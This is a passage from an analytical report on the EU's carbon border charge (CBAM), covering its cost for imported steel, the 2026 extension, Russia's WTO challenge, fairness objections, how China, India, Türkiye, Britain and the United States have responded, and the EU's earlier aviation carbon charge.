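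The table compares a country with no carbon price to one that charges €20 a ton on the same emissions the EU charges for. The 2034 column assumes that neither the mill nor the certificate price has changed.

| One ton of steel | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 2.5 tons | 2.5 tons |
| Free-permit deduction | 1.56 tons | none |
| Emissions charged | 0.94 tons | 2.5 tons |
| **Owed to the EU, no carbon price at home** | **€80** | **€213** |
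| **Owed to the EU, €20 carbon price at home** | **€61** | **€163** |
| Paid to the home government in that case | €19 | €50 |

The total is the same with or without the foreign carbon price. What changes is which government gets the money.

Importers owe less on steel from a cleaner mill. If the mill emitted only 1.6 tons per ton of steel, the importer would owe about €3 per ton of steel in 2026, but €136 in 2034. The phase-out of free permits raises the charge even on steel from very efficient mills, just as it raises costs for European mills.

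Verified data matter even more to the 2026 bill. The default value for Indian steel is 4.32 tons, or 4.75 with the mark-up. After the same deduction for free permits, the importer would owe €271, more than three times what it would owe with verified figures for the average mill. By 2028 the ratio would be about four. Johari puts it at nearly six, but subtracts the free permits only from the verified figure.

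Some foreign carbon prices would earn only a small deduction. India's new carbon market sets a target for emissions per unit of output, and a plant buys credits only for what it emits above the target. Suppose a steel mill has a target of 2.4 tons of CO2 per ton of steel but emits 2.5, and credits cost €10 per ton of CO2. The mill pays €1 per ton of steel, so the importer could deduct at most €1 per ton. Johari notes continuing disagreement over whether these credits count as a price paid at all.

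### From reporting to charging, and the deal of December 2026

Importers began reporting embedded emissions in October 2023 but owed nothing for them. The charge applies to goods imported since January 1, 2026. The EU starts selling certificates in February 2027, and importers have until September 30 of that year to hand them in for their 2026 imports.

On December 1, 2026, negotiators for the EU's member governments and the European Parliament agreed to extend the mechanism to 417 more products starting January 1, 2028. Most are industrial goods made largely of steel or aluminium. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

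The extension deals with leakage further along the supply chain. Suppose a machine contains a ton of the steel in the table. A European manufacturer that imports the steel pays the €80 charge, while a foreign manufacturer can use the same steel and ship the finished machine to Europe without paying it. The current charge may therefore keep some steelmaking in Europe at the expense of European manufacturers that use steel.

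The EU used three tests to choose products. Carbon must account for at least 5 percent of the product's cost, imports must make up at least 10 percent of the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. These tests leave out most consumer goods, for which the paperwork would probably cost more than it was worth. Members of the ozone treaty made a similar judgment when they dropped their plan to restrict electronics made with CFCs.

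The deal still needed formal adoption to become law as of December 2, according to Silva (2026) in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*. It includes a conditional "emergency brake" for times when prices spike. That may reassure European buyers, but it could also make foreign producers doubt that the charge is permanent.

The deal also strengthens the rules against avoidance. One concern is what officials call resource shuffling. If a country has one clean mill and nine dirty ones, it can send the clean mill's steel to Europe and sell the other mills' steel elsewhere. The EU then collects very little, and the country's emissions don't change.

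In *CBAM turns inward*, written for the think tank ECDPM in October 2026, Moreschi and Medinilla described criteria under discussion that could stop producers in high-risk countries from using their actual emissions figures. This would make shuffling harder, but a clean mill could pay more because of the country it was in.

### In what sense is it a club?

CBAM has some features of a climate club, but it charges goods, whereas Nordhaus's club would penalize countries. Steel from a mill with no emissions enters the EU without a CBAM charge even if the mill's country has no climate policy.

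The two penalties also differ in size. At an illustrative steel price of €600 a ton, the €80 charge equals a tariff of about 13 percent. That is far above the 2 percent Nordhaus suggested, but it applies to only a few goods, so a country that sells Europe mainly clothing or software has almost nothing to lose.

Partial effort also counts under CBAM, unlike in Nordhaus's all-or-nothing design. An EU importer gets credit for each euro of carbon price the producer has paid.

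The exemption for countries in or linked to the EU's permit market is the closest the mechanism comes to club membership. These countries accept a common carbon price, and their exports enter the EU without the carbon charge. The United Kingdom could qualify once its planned link to the EU's market is complete. But linking requires a country to adopt a system much like the EU's, which few countries outside Europe are likely to want.

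Other governments are left with the deduction, but to benefit from it they may have to charge for much more than their exports to the EU. Suppose a country makes 10 million tons of steel a year, all with the emissions in the table, and sells 1 million tons to the EU. If it matches the EU's carbon price, its government collects the €80 million that would otherwise have gone to Europe. But unless it can charge exporters alone, it must also collect about €720 million on the other 9 million tons. That money stays in the country, but local steelmakers and their customers have to pay it, and they will presumably object. The incentive to match the EU's price is strongest where Europe buys a large share of an industry's output.

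This is one reason to expect a modest effect on policies abroad. Nordhaus expected the same of carbon duties in general. Moreschi and Medinilla are more positive and credit the deduction with spreading carbon pricing to several countries.

CBAM is at least a believable threat because it also protects the EU's own producers, as the ozone treaty's trade ban does for its members' producers. The EU therefore has a reason to keep charging importers even if no foreign government responds.

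### The case at the World Trade Organization

Russia made the first formal challenge to CBAM at the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). Its request for consultations, the first step in a dispute, was dated May 12, 2025, and reached the other members a week later. The EU refused talks, citing the war in Ukraine. In July 2026 it also blocked Russia's first request for a panel of judges, but under WTO rules one country can't block a second request. The WTO agreed to a panel on September 25 (Ziegler, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*, 2026). Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026).

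Commentators also write of an Indian challenge. Johari counts 29 formal objections by India at the WTO between 2020 and 2024, but a country can object there many times without starting a legal dispute. TWN, a network of development groups, has reported that many other developing countries have opposed the charge in the WTO's environment committee.

Russia's objections include how the EU calculates emissions, its default values and its verification rules, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*. Russia also challenges the free permits. The EU has so far responded in little detail. In July 2026, it called CBAM "non-discriminatory and even-handed" but declined to elaborate on an agenda item that Russia had requested (*EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, published by the EU's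 diplomatic service, EEAS). Most of the detailed arguments on both sides therefore come from lawyers and scholars.

**Most-favoured-nation treatment.** *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) explains that a WTO member must treat all its trading partners equally. Critics can point out that two identical steel beams may face different charges because they come from different countries. Default values vary by country, a foreign carbon price lowers the bill, and goods from Norway and Switzerland are exempt. The EU's defenders can answer that it applies one formula to everyone, and that the results differ because emissions and carbon prices differ. This answer works well for verified emissions but less well for default values, which make a producer's bill depend on its country's figures.

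**Tariff limits.** Each WTO member has promised not to charge duties above certain rates. Johari considers CBAM a violation on its face, because importers pay it on top of the normal duty. But the same article of the trade treaty allows a charge at the border equivalent to a tax on domestic goods. The dispute is over whether an obligation to buy permits is enough like a tax to qualify.

Under the **national treatment** rule, a WTO member may not treat imports worse than domestic goods. The EU's basic defense is that both pay the same carbon price, since the charge on imports is reduced to reflect the free permits EU producers receive. A harder question is whether high-emission and low-emission steel are "like" products. If they are, the EU may have to treat them alike, and Johari notes that scholars disagree about this. Importers also have to deal with foreign verifiers and default emissions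 values that include a markup.

As part of its case, Russia argues that the EU's free permits are export subsidies, which WTO rules prohibit. The EU gives more free permits to industries at risk of leakage, defined as those whose trade intensity multiplied by their emissions intensity is above 0.2. Because trade intensity includes exports, Russia argues that the EU is rewarding companies for exporting.

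Take a hypothetical industry with an emissions intensity of 1, whose imports and exports are each worth 15 percent of the European market. Its score is 0.30, so it qualifies, but without the exports it would score only 0.15. But an industry with enough imports could qualify without exporting anything, and an individual company doesn't have to export to receive the free permits. Russia would also have to show that a free permit is a subsidy.

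### The environmental exceptions

Even if CBAM breaks the rules on tariffs or discrimination, Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) may excuse it if the EU can pass two tests. First, the measure must serve one of the listed purposes, such as protecting life or health, or conserving "exhaustible natural resources" alongside limits on domestic production or consumption. Second, the EU must not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail," or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

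The EU has a good chance of passing the first test. It limits its own emissions, and Mavroidis and Tarr point out that a panel in an earlier dispute between Indonesia and the EU over palm oil accepted that cutting greenhouse gases helps conserve an exhaustible resource.

The second test is harder. In the leading precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. Its Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 1998, partly because Caribbean countries had received technical help and three years to adapt, while the Asian countries had four months. It also objected to forcing other countries to adopt essentially the same rules. But in 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed for foreign programs of comparable effectiveness.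 WTO law therefore allows a country to restrict imports because of how foreigners produced them, if it applies the restriction fairly and flexibly.

Johari argues that CBAM repeats the faults of the first shrimp ban, partly because its benchmarks, drawn from Europe's best plants, force others to match them. This argument seems weak, because the benchmark only sets the size of the free-permit deduction, and a European mill with the same emissions would also have to pay for the excess. The argument about default values is stronger, since they fall hardest on producers that can't afford verification.

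The EU's flexibility is also open to dispute, because the deduction covers carbon prices but not the cost of other climate policies. If a government makes its steel mills install cleaner furnaces, the EU does not deduct the cost of the furnaces, although the steel's lower embedded emissions do reduce the charge. Mavroidis and Tarr give the example of Bhutan, which has net-zero emissions without a carbon price, and expect penalizing such a country to provoke resistance.

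*The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* concludes that the mechanism is compatible with WTO law overall. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU is also confident of this and has agreed to take part in the dispute panel Russia requested.

Russia might gain little from winning its WTO case. The EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations toward Russia on security grounds, so Russia can't expect better access to the European market while the war continues. The WTO also hasn't been able to guarantee a binding appeal since December 2019, because its Appellate Body no longer functions. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing. The ruling may matter more to other exporters and to governments considering their own border charges.

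### A club designed to fit existing law

Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law before starting a club. Mavroidis and Tarr reply that WTO members have passed only two amendments, and each took about twenty years. Their 2026 proposal relies instead on trade law's existing environmental exceptions, so that a club could start at once.

Each member would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with a target every five years, and could use any policy that WTO rules allow. This approach avoids the problem with Bhutan, fits the shrimp ruling better than a required carbon price would, and would allow the United States to join without a carbon tax. Members that missed a target would face rising tariffs themselves, which addresses Barrett's worry about countries that join a treaty and then don't comply.

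The tariffs and export taxes on outsiders' trade in carbon-intensive goods are clearly connected to emissions, but the club's surcharge of up to 10 percent on most of their other goods is harder to defend. Mavroidis and Tarr argue that WTO law requires only a reasonable relation between the discrimination and the goal, and that the surcharge serves the goal by making countries join. A WTO panel might well disagree. An outsider that had cut its emissions as fast as the members would still pay the surcharge, because it depends on membership. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by exempting non-members that met its limits, and a similar exemption might help here.

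Mavroidis and Tarr believe a panel would uphold the club but admit that it raises unsettled questions. They think CBAM helps protect European producers and reduce leakage but is too weak to cause large emissions cuts abroad.

### The fairness objection

Under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities." All should act, but rich countries should lead because they have done more of the damage and can better afford the cost. The EU is responsible for 22 percent of all the carbon dioxide countries have emitted, and India for 3.4 percent, according to Johari. Emissions per person are about 7 tons a year in the EU and 1.9 in India. CBAM nevertheless applies the same carbon price to Indian steel as to German steel and sends the revenue to Europe.

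Nordhaus's and Iverson's clubs would both ask less of poorer countries, and the ozone treaty gave them extra time and money.

The losses are probably small for the world as a whole. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, estimated in 2021 that a charge of $44 a ton would reduce developing countries' income by $5.9 billion a year and raise developed countries' income by $2.5 billion. That estimate came before the final rules, and certificates now cost about twice that $44. It is also a poor guide to the effect on particular countries or companies, since the burden falls mostly on the few that sell Europe a lot of metal, cement or fertilizer.

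Smaller producers may suffer the most. About 40 percent of Indian steel comes from a part of the industry made up mainly of small and medium-sized firms. Johari writes that these firms lack equipment to monitor emissions continuously and can't pay for verification. In the earlier example, verified figures save €191 per ton of steel in 2026. A company that exports 100,000 tons would save €19 million, which should easily pay for a verifier. One that exports 500 tons would save less than €100,000 and would still need to buy equipment and find an available verifier.

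Critics also question how much CBAM would reduce global emissions. Johari cites an OECD estimate of only 0.54 percent. This objection is fair if the EU presents the charge as a way to cut foreign emissions, but less persuasive if the aim is to prevent leakage, because the charge also helps the EU keep a high carbon price at home.

One answer to the fairness objection is to exempt poorer countries. *The International Law Reading* recommends special treatment for the least developed countries, a UN category of the very poorest. Their heavy industry is small, so the risk of leakage would probably be low. But India isn't in this category, and exempting it would undermine the charge, since steelmakers could avoid Europe's carbon price by producing there. Johari proposes a narrower concession, with lower mark-ups on default values for poorer countries. The EU would give up less this way, because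 producers with verified emissions would still pay the full carbon price.

Another answer is for the EU to charge every producer the same price but spend the revenue on cleaner factories in the exporting countries. This could limit leakage without the EU profiting from poorer countries' exports. The EU would have to avoid paying exporters per ton of steel sold, because that would cancel the charge. Johari supports this kind of fund, but the regulation doesn't require one. According to Moreschi and Medinilla, both the Parliament and the member governments rejected a Commission proposal to accept certain international carbon credits toward the charge. That proposal might have sent some money to projects abroad.

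Exporting countries can also keep the revenue by setting their own carbon price, which the EU deducts from its own charge. The EU can cite this deduction when accused of profiteering, but the argument is weaker for governments that can't yet measure and tax industrial emissions.

Technical help is the cheapest remedy. More verifiers and monitoring equipment would let small companies pay for their actual emissions, and the EU would lose only the revenue from inflated default values. Such help might also strengthen the EU's legal position, since the United States lost the first shrimp case partly because it had helped some countries adapt and not others.

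## How other countries have responded to the EU carbon charge

Since the European Commission proposed CBAM in July 2021, several of the EU's trading partners have set up or extended carbon markets. Others have threatened countermeasures or opened inquiries, and Russia has challenged the charge at the WTO. By early December 2026, no government appeared to have penalized European goods because of the charge. But the new carbon markets are weaker than they look, because most factories in them pay for few or none of their emissions.

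Foreign governments' responses matter because the charge does little for the climate by itself. Paola Rocchi, in an article for the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a model in which CBAM lowers global carbon dioxide emissions by less than 0.2 percent by 2040, while EU emissions rise slightly because some heavy industry moves back there. Rocchi expects the indirect effects to be larger, and writes that Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye have sped up work on their carbon markets partly because of CBAM.

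It is hard to say how much the EU charge influenced other countries' decisions to price carbon. Governments had their own reasons to do so, and some had plans before the EU proposed its charge. A statistical comparison of countries that sell Europe a lot of steel and cement with countries that sell it little would be hard to interpret. The most exposed countries tend to be Europe's neighbors, which often copy EU law anyway, and only a few have acted so far. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the timing and design of each system and from what governments and companies have said.

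### Türkiye

The charge should be most likely to work in Türkiye, which sends about 40 percent of its exports to the EU. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, Türkiye is among the first countries to join a climate club founded by the EU and the United States.

The Turkish government published the main rules for its emissions trading system in August 2026, and rules for the market followed on October 21. The system will affect energy, metals, cement, chemicals, glass and ceramics, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish industry focuses on transformation under Emissions Trading System*. Topçular (2026) reported in *Kâğıt üstünde iklim reformu* ("Climate reform on paper") that the system covers about 250 million of the more than 550 million tons that Türkiye emits.

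The first two years of Türkiye's emissions trading system, 2026 and 2027, are a pilot in which companies get all their permits free. Auctions begin in 2028, according to Haberler's *Türkiye Emisyon Ticaret Sistemi'nde 2026-2027 pilot dönemi belirlendi* (2026). The EU has included the Turkish system among those whose carbon price importers can deduct from the EU charge, but they can deduct only what a producer actually paid. Importers of steel made during the pilot will therefore probably owe about as much as if Türkiye had no carbon market.

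Türkiye was already studying a carbon market in the 2010s, with help from the World Bank, and large plants have had to monitor their emissions since then, so the idea didn't come from the EU. The government also had a diplomatic reason to launch the system in 2026, because it was about to host the COP31 climate conference. Anadolu Agency's *Emisyon Ticaret Sistemi, Türkiye'nin iklim hedefleri için önem taşıyor* links the two events. Still, Türkiye's 2025 climate law also allows it to set up its own carbon border charge, which looks a lot like imitation. CBAM probably affected the timing and details of the carbon market more than the decision to have one. The first auctions will be a better test of CBAM's influence, since Turkish companies will then have to pay.

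### India

India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme sets targets for emissions per unit of output at 490 industrial plants, according to Prokerala's *India, EU agree to continue talks on CBAM issue* (2026). Plants buy credits only for emissions above their targets, so what Indian industry pays cannot be stated as a single price.

The carbon market grew out of a program for trading energy-efficiency certificates that India has run since 2012. India's parliament passed the law behind the market in December 2022, after the EU proposed CBAM but before it adopted it, so the timing is consistent with either explanation.

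There is better evidence that CBAM has changed what some Indian companies want. *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (IANS, 2026) reports that in July 2026 industry experts called for a stronger domestic carbon market and help with small companies' compliance costs, citing CBAM's effect on exports. If exporters start to prefer paying their own government, a foreign charge can shift the domestic conflicts that matter most in Aklin and Mildenberger's account.

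Although India publicly opposes the charge, it has raised the same point in talks with the EU to try to reduce what its exporters owe. In New Delhi on October 12, 2026, India's power secretary presented the scheme to the head of the European Commission's tax and customs department. The two sides agreed to continue technical talks on recognizing carbon prices and measuring emissions.

### China

China's national carbon market began in 2021 with power plants. In March 2025 the government extended it to steel, cement and aluminium, so that it covered about 3 billion more tons of emissions a year, roughly as much as the whole EU emits. CBAM also covers all three industries, which suggests but does not prove that the EU influenced the decision.

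But by 2016 the Chinese government had already named steel, building materials and nonferrous metals among the industries it meant to include. The EU is also a small customer for Chinese steel. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM* for the climate think tank Sandbag, puts the exports that CBAM covers at 0.8 percent of China's flat steel production. It seems unlikely that China would regulate its whole steel industry mainly to protect such a small share of its sales. CBAM may still have influenced which industries China included first, and when.

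In November 2026 the EU listed China's carbon market among those that qualify for a deduction from its carbon charge. Only permits that companies paid for can count, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). Neder expects the resulting discounts to be very small.

Suppose a Chinese mill emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and gets 95 percent of its permits free. It buys permits for the other 0.1 tons at €13 per ton, about the Chinese price in late 2024, and so pays €1.30 per ton of steel. In 2034, with no free-permit deduction left and a certificate price of €85, the importer would owe the EU €170 per ton of steel and could deduct €1.30.

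That €1.30 understates how strongly the Chinese market encourages the mill to cut emissions. If the mill's free permits don't shrink when it becomes cleaner, each ton it avoids still saves it €13, or earns it €13 if it has permits to sell. The EU deducts the average cost of a ton of emissions (here 65 cents), but the mill's incentive depends on the cost of the next ton. A government can therefore give its factories a real reason to cut emissions, and the EU will still deduct almost nothing. The EU can answer that the deduction is meant to prevent double payment, and that the mill has paid very little in China.

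Rocchi's model suggests that China's choices also affect India's. If China adopts a carbon price in line with the EU's, India loses the advantage it would otherwise have gained over China in the European market, whereas China's exports to Europe hardly change if India alone adopts one. The ozone treaty had a similar but stronger effect, because each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the others. Chinese carbon prices are currently too low to put much pressure on India.

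### Britain, Norway and Iceland

The countries that have aligned most clearly with the EU already had a high carbon price. British factories were part of the EU's permit market until the end of 2020, and Britain has run a similar market since. In December 2023 the British government announced its own carbon border charge, to start in 2027.

Britain and the EU announced in May 2025 that they would work toward linking their permit markets, which would exempt British goods from CBAM. The British government said this would save companies from paying £800 million into the EU's budget. Few governments have cited the EU charge so plainly as a reason for a carbon pricing decision. British permits, which had been cheaper than European ones, rose sharply in the first half of 2025 as traders came to expect a link. The two sides confirmed the plan at their November 2026 summit. Until the link is complete,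 importers can deduct the British carbon price from the CBAM charge.

Norway and Iceland, whose companies already trade permits in the EU's carbon market, will apply CBAM to their own imports from January 1, 2027. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026) reports that goods from outside the enlarged area will face the same rules wherever they enter it. A climate club would grow in this way, with new members accepting the carbon price and penalizing outsiders. But these two countries are small and had accepted the EU's carbon price long before CBAM existed, so their entry adds little to the pressure on other countries.

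### China's warning and its December consultation

Governments that dislike the charge have responded in ways that differ a good deal in seriousness.

| | Protest or threat | Inquiry or legal case | Penalty over CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Promised "all necessary measures," January 2026 | Public consultation, December 2026 | None so far |
| United States | Calls the charge discriminatory | Trade Representative's inquiry, October 2026 | None apparent |
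| India | Joined a BRICS statement against such charges, August 2026 | Objections at the WTO, but no formal dispute | None apparent |
| Russia | Objects to the charge and to the EU's free permits | WTO panel, September 2026 | None apparent |

China warned the EU within days of the charge taking full effect, according to Caixin Global's *China Threatens EU After Carbon Border Tax Takes Effect* (2026), but took no countermeasures over the next eleven months. On December 1, 2026, the day EU negotiators agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products, China's Ministry of Commerce asked for public comments on both the charge and the extension.

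The ministry is asking whether the EU measures break trade agreements between China and the EU and whether they discriminate against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026). It also asks how it should respond. Comments are open until December 31. The ministry had not begun a formal trade barrier investigation or taken countermeasures, according to Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion of Carbon Border* (2026), but it is asking the kind of questions that such an investigation would need to answer.

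China could lose more under the extension, which covers machinery, car parts and household appliances. China's chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics said the extension overlaps substantially with its members' products. Neder estimated that, once the charge is fully phased in, an earlier version with only 180 added products would add €632 million a year to the €1,385 million due on the Chinese goods already covered.

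Some in Indian business responded to CBAM by asking for a stronger carbon market at home. The Chinese machinery chamber and the country's nonferrous metals association instead backed the ministry's consultation. The metals association said that CBAM had already burdened Chinese companies and might create unfair barriers. A foreign charge can lead exporters to support either a carbon price or retaliation, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

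### The American inquiry

The United States has mostly tried to get CBAM softened. After it raised concerns about smaller American companies, the EU committed in the joint statement on their August 2025 trade deal to work on more flexibility in how it applies the charge. The commitment did not exempt American goods.

In October 2026 the US Trade Representative's office began asking whether CBAM and the proposals to expand it harm American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reported that the American government considers the charge a discriminatory trade rule. A US Energy Department laboratory was already studying the charge's effect on exporters, and had received comments in August from C2ES (2026), an American climate policy group.

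The inquiry is a request for comments and imposes no measures. It did not stop the EU, whose negotiators agreed on the expansion less than two months later.

American heavy industry may not suffer. In Rocchi's model, the EU imports less from China, India and Russia and more from cleaner producers such as the United States. American steelmakers, who mostly melt scrap in electric furnaces, could gain customers in Europe. Companies further down the supply chain have more reason to worry, since the expansion would make them account for the emissions in each machine they export.

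Some American lawmakers want to copy the charge rather than fight it. *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) describes bills ranging from standalone carbon tariffs to border measures tied to a domestic climate policy. A standalone tariff would protect American factories and penalize dirtier foreign ones, but it would place no new obligation on American companies to cut emissions. The American proposal in the failed steel talks had much the same weakness.

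### American tariffs that have other grounds

In July 2026 the United States put tariffs on 60 trading partners, including the EU, but its stated reason was forced labor, not CBAM. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said these partners had failed to introduce and enforce a ban on imports made with forced labor, according to B.T.'s *USA's handelsrepræsentant forsvarer amerikanske toldsatser mod EU* (2026). The tariffs replaced a 10 percent global tariff that was about to expire. Greer was also continuing an inquiry into industrial overcapacity in 16 economies, including the EU, which could lead to more tariffs.

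A separate dispute concerns EU rules on companies' environmental and human rights records, rather than CBAM's charge on goods. In August 2026 the United States threatened to act unless the EU reined in those rules, according to *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026).

At a Harvard forum in December, Greer described tariffs as a way to bring back industry, raise wages and reduce the trade deficit, according to *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum* (Furman, 2026). A government with those aims would probably put tariffs on Europe whether or not Europe charged for carbon. This makes it harder to tell whether an American tariff is retaliation for CBAM. It may also make the threat of retaliation less of a deterrent, because the EU can't count on avoiding tariffs by giving up CBAM.

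The July tariffs show how quickly such a dispute could escalate. The United States put a tariff on other countries' goods because it objected to what their governments had failed to regulate. It could also impose tariffs based on a finding that CBAM discriminates.

### India's trade deal and the BRICS statement

India had a better opportunity than most countries to bargain over CBAM because it was negotiating a trade agreement with the EU, but it didn't get an exemption. In February 2026, a German official said that the charge remained intact under the agreement and that technical talks would address India's concerns, according to Deccan Herald's *Carbon tax remains intact in India-EU FTA; technical talks to address concerns* (2026). In July, an official still expected the agreement to address the difficulties with CBAM, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address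 CBAM Hurdles, Says Official* (2026).

Technical talks could produce more verifiers or a simpler way to deduct Indian carbon costs, and small companies need the help. Das (2026) writes in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that small Indian exporters, especially of steel, already face extra costs and weaker European demand.

India has been harsher when speaking alongside other countries. In August 2026 it chaired a meeting of environment ministers from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. The ministers rejected carbon border charges as trade barriers against developing countries, according to *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers* (Choubey, 2026). In the days before COP31, *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (Euronews,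 2026) warned of a conflict at the conference and described growing opposition to the EU charge around the world.

India seems to have put its trade agreement with the EU ahead of fighting CBAM. Its exporters gain from better access to the whole European market, while the charge affects only a few industries. In Böhringer and colleagues' model, India also cooperates when the coalition demands only modest cuts. In practice, India has adopted a mild carbon price and protested publicly but imposed no penalty, a combination the model doesn't allow.

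Russia took the strongest legal action by bringing the WTO case, but the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions had already damaged its trade with the EU, so its response is a poor guide to what a country with normal trade relations would do.

### Sending Europe the cleanest steel

Exporters can also reduce the charge without government help, through the resource shuffling described earlier. They send Europe their cleanest steel, and total emissions stay the same.

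China can easily do this because Europe buys so little of its output. Neder's example is a plant that the steel company Baowu has built in Zhanjiang. It can make a million tons of iron a year and is designed to run on hydrogen. Mixed with an equal amount of scrap, that iron could make almost all the flat steel that China sells to the EU under CBAM. China's other mills, which make more than 99 percent of its flat steel, would not have to change anything.

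The savings are large. Neder estimates the yearly effect from 2034, when the charge will be fully phased in, on the goods that CBAM now covers. As European factories lose their free permits, steel prices in Europe should rise, and foreign sellers will earn more too.

| € million a year, 2034 | Exports with average Chinese emissions | Cleanest output sent to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| CBAM fees | 1,385 | 303 |
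| Extra revenue from higher European prices | 450 | 450 |
| **Net cost to Chinese trade** | **935** | **−147 (a gain)** |

Redirecting clean output would thus turn a cost of €935 million into a gain of €147 million. This might help explain why China has made more threats than it has carried out, although its government may doubt that the EU will keep allowing such redirection. Neder notes that the EU is gradually closing the remaining ways to avoid the charge.

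Redirection can sometimes help the climate. If a company builds a clean plant because European customers will pay more for its steel, and that steel replaces dirtier steel, emissions fall. If the plant already existed, or the company would have built it anyway, only the steel's destination changes. A shipment's emissions figures are the same in both cases, so the EU can't use them to tell which one applies.

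Very small exporters may not respond at all. For flat steel, Neder calculates that a company selling less than about 550 tons a year to the EU in 2026 may be better off accepting the default emissions values than paying for actual data. Its charge would then stay the same even if its mill became cleaner.

### Keeping the revenue at home

A government can also use the EU's deduction to collect the money itself. The cheapest way would be a carbon tax only on exports to Europe, which would cost domestic customers nothing but would not reduce the country's other emissions.

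Under the EU's rules of November 2026, a foreign carbon price counts only if it is binding and applies to goods sold at home as well as to exports, according to Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. The EU also subtracts free permits, exemptions and refunds, so producers get no credit for tax that their government hands back. To get credit for their actual payments, producers must report what they paid, with evidence, and have an independent certifier check the report. An importer that uses default emissions values can deduct only a default carbon price set by the European Commission.

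These conditions make the deduction a better reward for real climate policy, but they also make it expensive to earn. For each ton of flat steel that China sells to the EU under CBAM, it makes about 125 tons in all. To keep the full charge on that one ton, the Chinese government would have to impose a carbon price as high as Europe's on the other 124 as well, which no finance ministry would do just for the CBAM revenue. The deduction is far more attractive to a country such as Türkiye, which sells Europe a much larger share of its steel.

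Nordhaus's flat tariff would put far more pressure on a country like China than the EU charge would. Neder estimates that fees on the Chinese goods now covered would reach about €1.4 billion a year in 2034. That is less than 0.3 percent of the more than €500 billion in goods the EU buys from China each year. A flat 2 percent tariff on all those goods would come to over €10 billion a year.

### Before the first payment

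All of these responses came before anyone had bought a CBAM certificate. Importers have owed the charge since January 2026, but the EU doesn't start selling certificates until February 2027. The charge is also small now compared with 2034, when the free permits will be gone.

The early record still has some value. A threat is supposed to work before anyone carries it out, and South Korea joined the ozone treaty before the ban on imported products took effect. Britain's decision to link its market and India's interest in having its carbon price recognized are both responses to future payments. Governments also need years to set up a carbon market, so a low price in 2026 may be a first step. The EU gave away most permits when its carbon market began.

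The lack of retaliation could mean that other countries have accepted the charge, or that it hasn't yet cost them enough to justify a trade war. China's consultation began only when the EU moved to cover machinery and appliances, which suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. The charge on those goods would start in 2028, the same year Türkiye plans to begin auctioning permits.

Rocchi warns that CBAM will lose much of its influence if companies and governments see changes to its rules as inconsistent or politically driven. A government that expects the EU to back down has more reason to keep threatening it than to raise its own carbon price.

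## Airlines in 2012 and shipping in 2025: outsiders that fought back

The EU has backed down over a carbon charge before. In January 2012 it began charging foreign airlines for their emissions, and by November it had offered to suspend the charge on flights between Europe and the rest of the world. In October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia stalled a worldwide charge on ships before it could start. In both cases, opponents threatened to make backing the charge expensive for governments.

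### The charge on foreign airlines

A 2008 directive brought aviation into the EU's permit market from January 1, 2012. It covered almost every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality, and counted emissions over the whole route. U.S. airlines estimated that only about 9 percent of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace, but the airline needed permits for all of them.

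A practical reason for this was that a charge limited to European airspace would have missed most of the emissions from long flights.

The cost to passengers was small. Airlines as a group received 85 percent of the 2012 permits free, and the European Commission expected the rule to add between €2 and €12 to a transatlantic ticket. The range is wide because airlines might charge passengers for the value of permits they received free. Suppose a round trip emits one ton of carbon dioxide per passenger, a permit costs €8, and the airline gets three-quarters of its permits free. The airline spends €2 per passenger on the rest. But it could have sold the free permits for €6, so it may try to raise the fare by the full €8. In practice, Delta added a surcharge of $3 each way.

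The directive also allowed the EU to exempt flights arriving from a country that took its own measures to limit aviation emissions. CBAM's deduction for foreign carbon prices works similarly.

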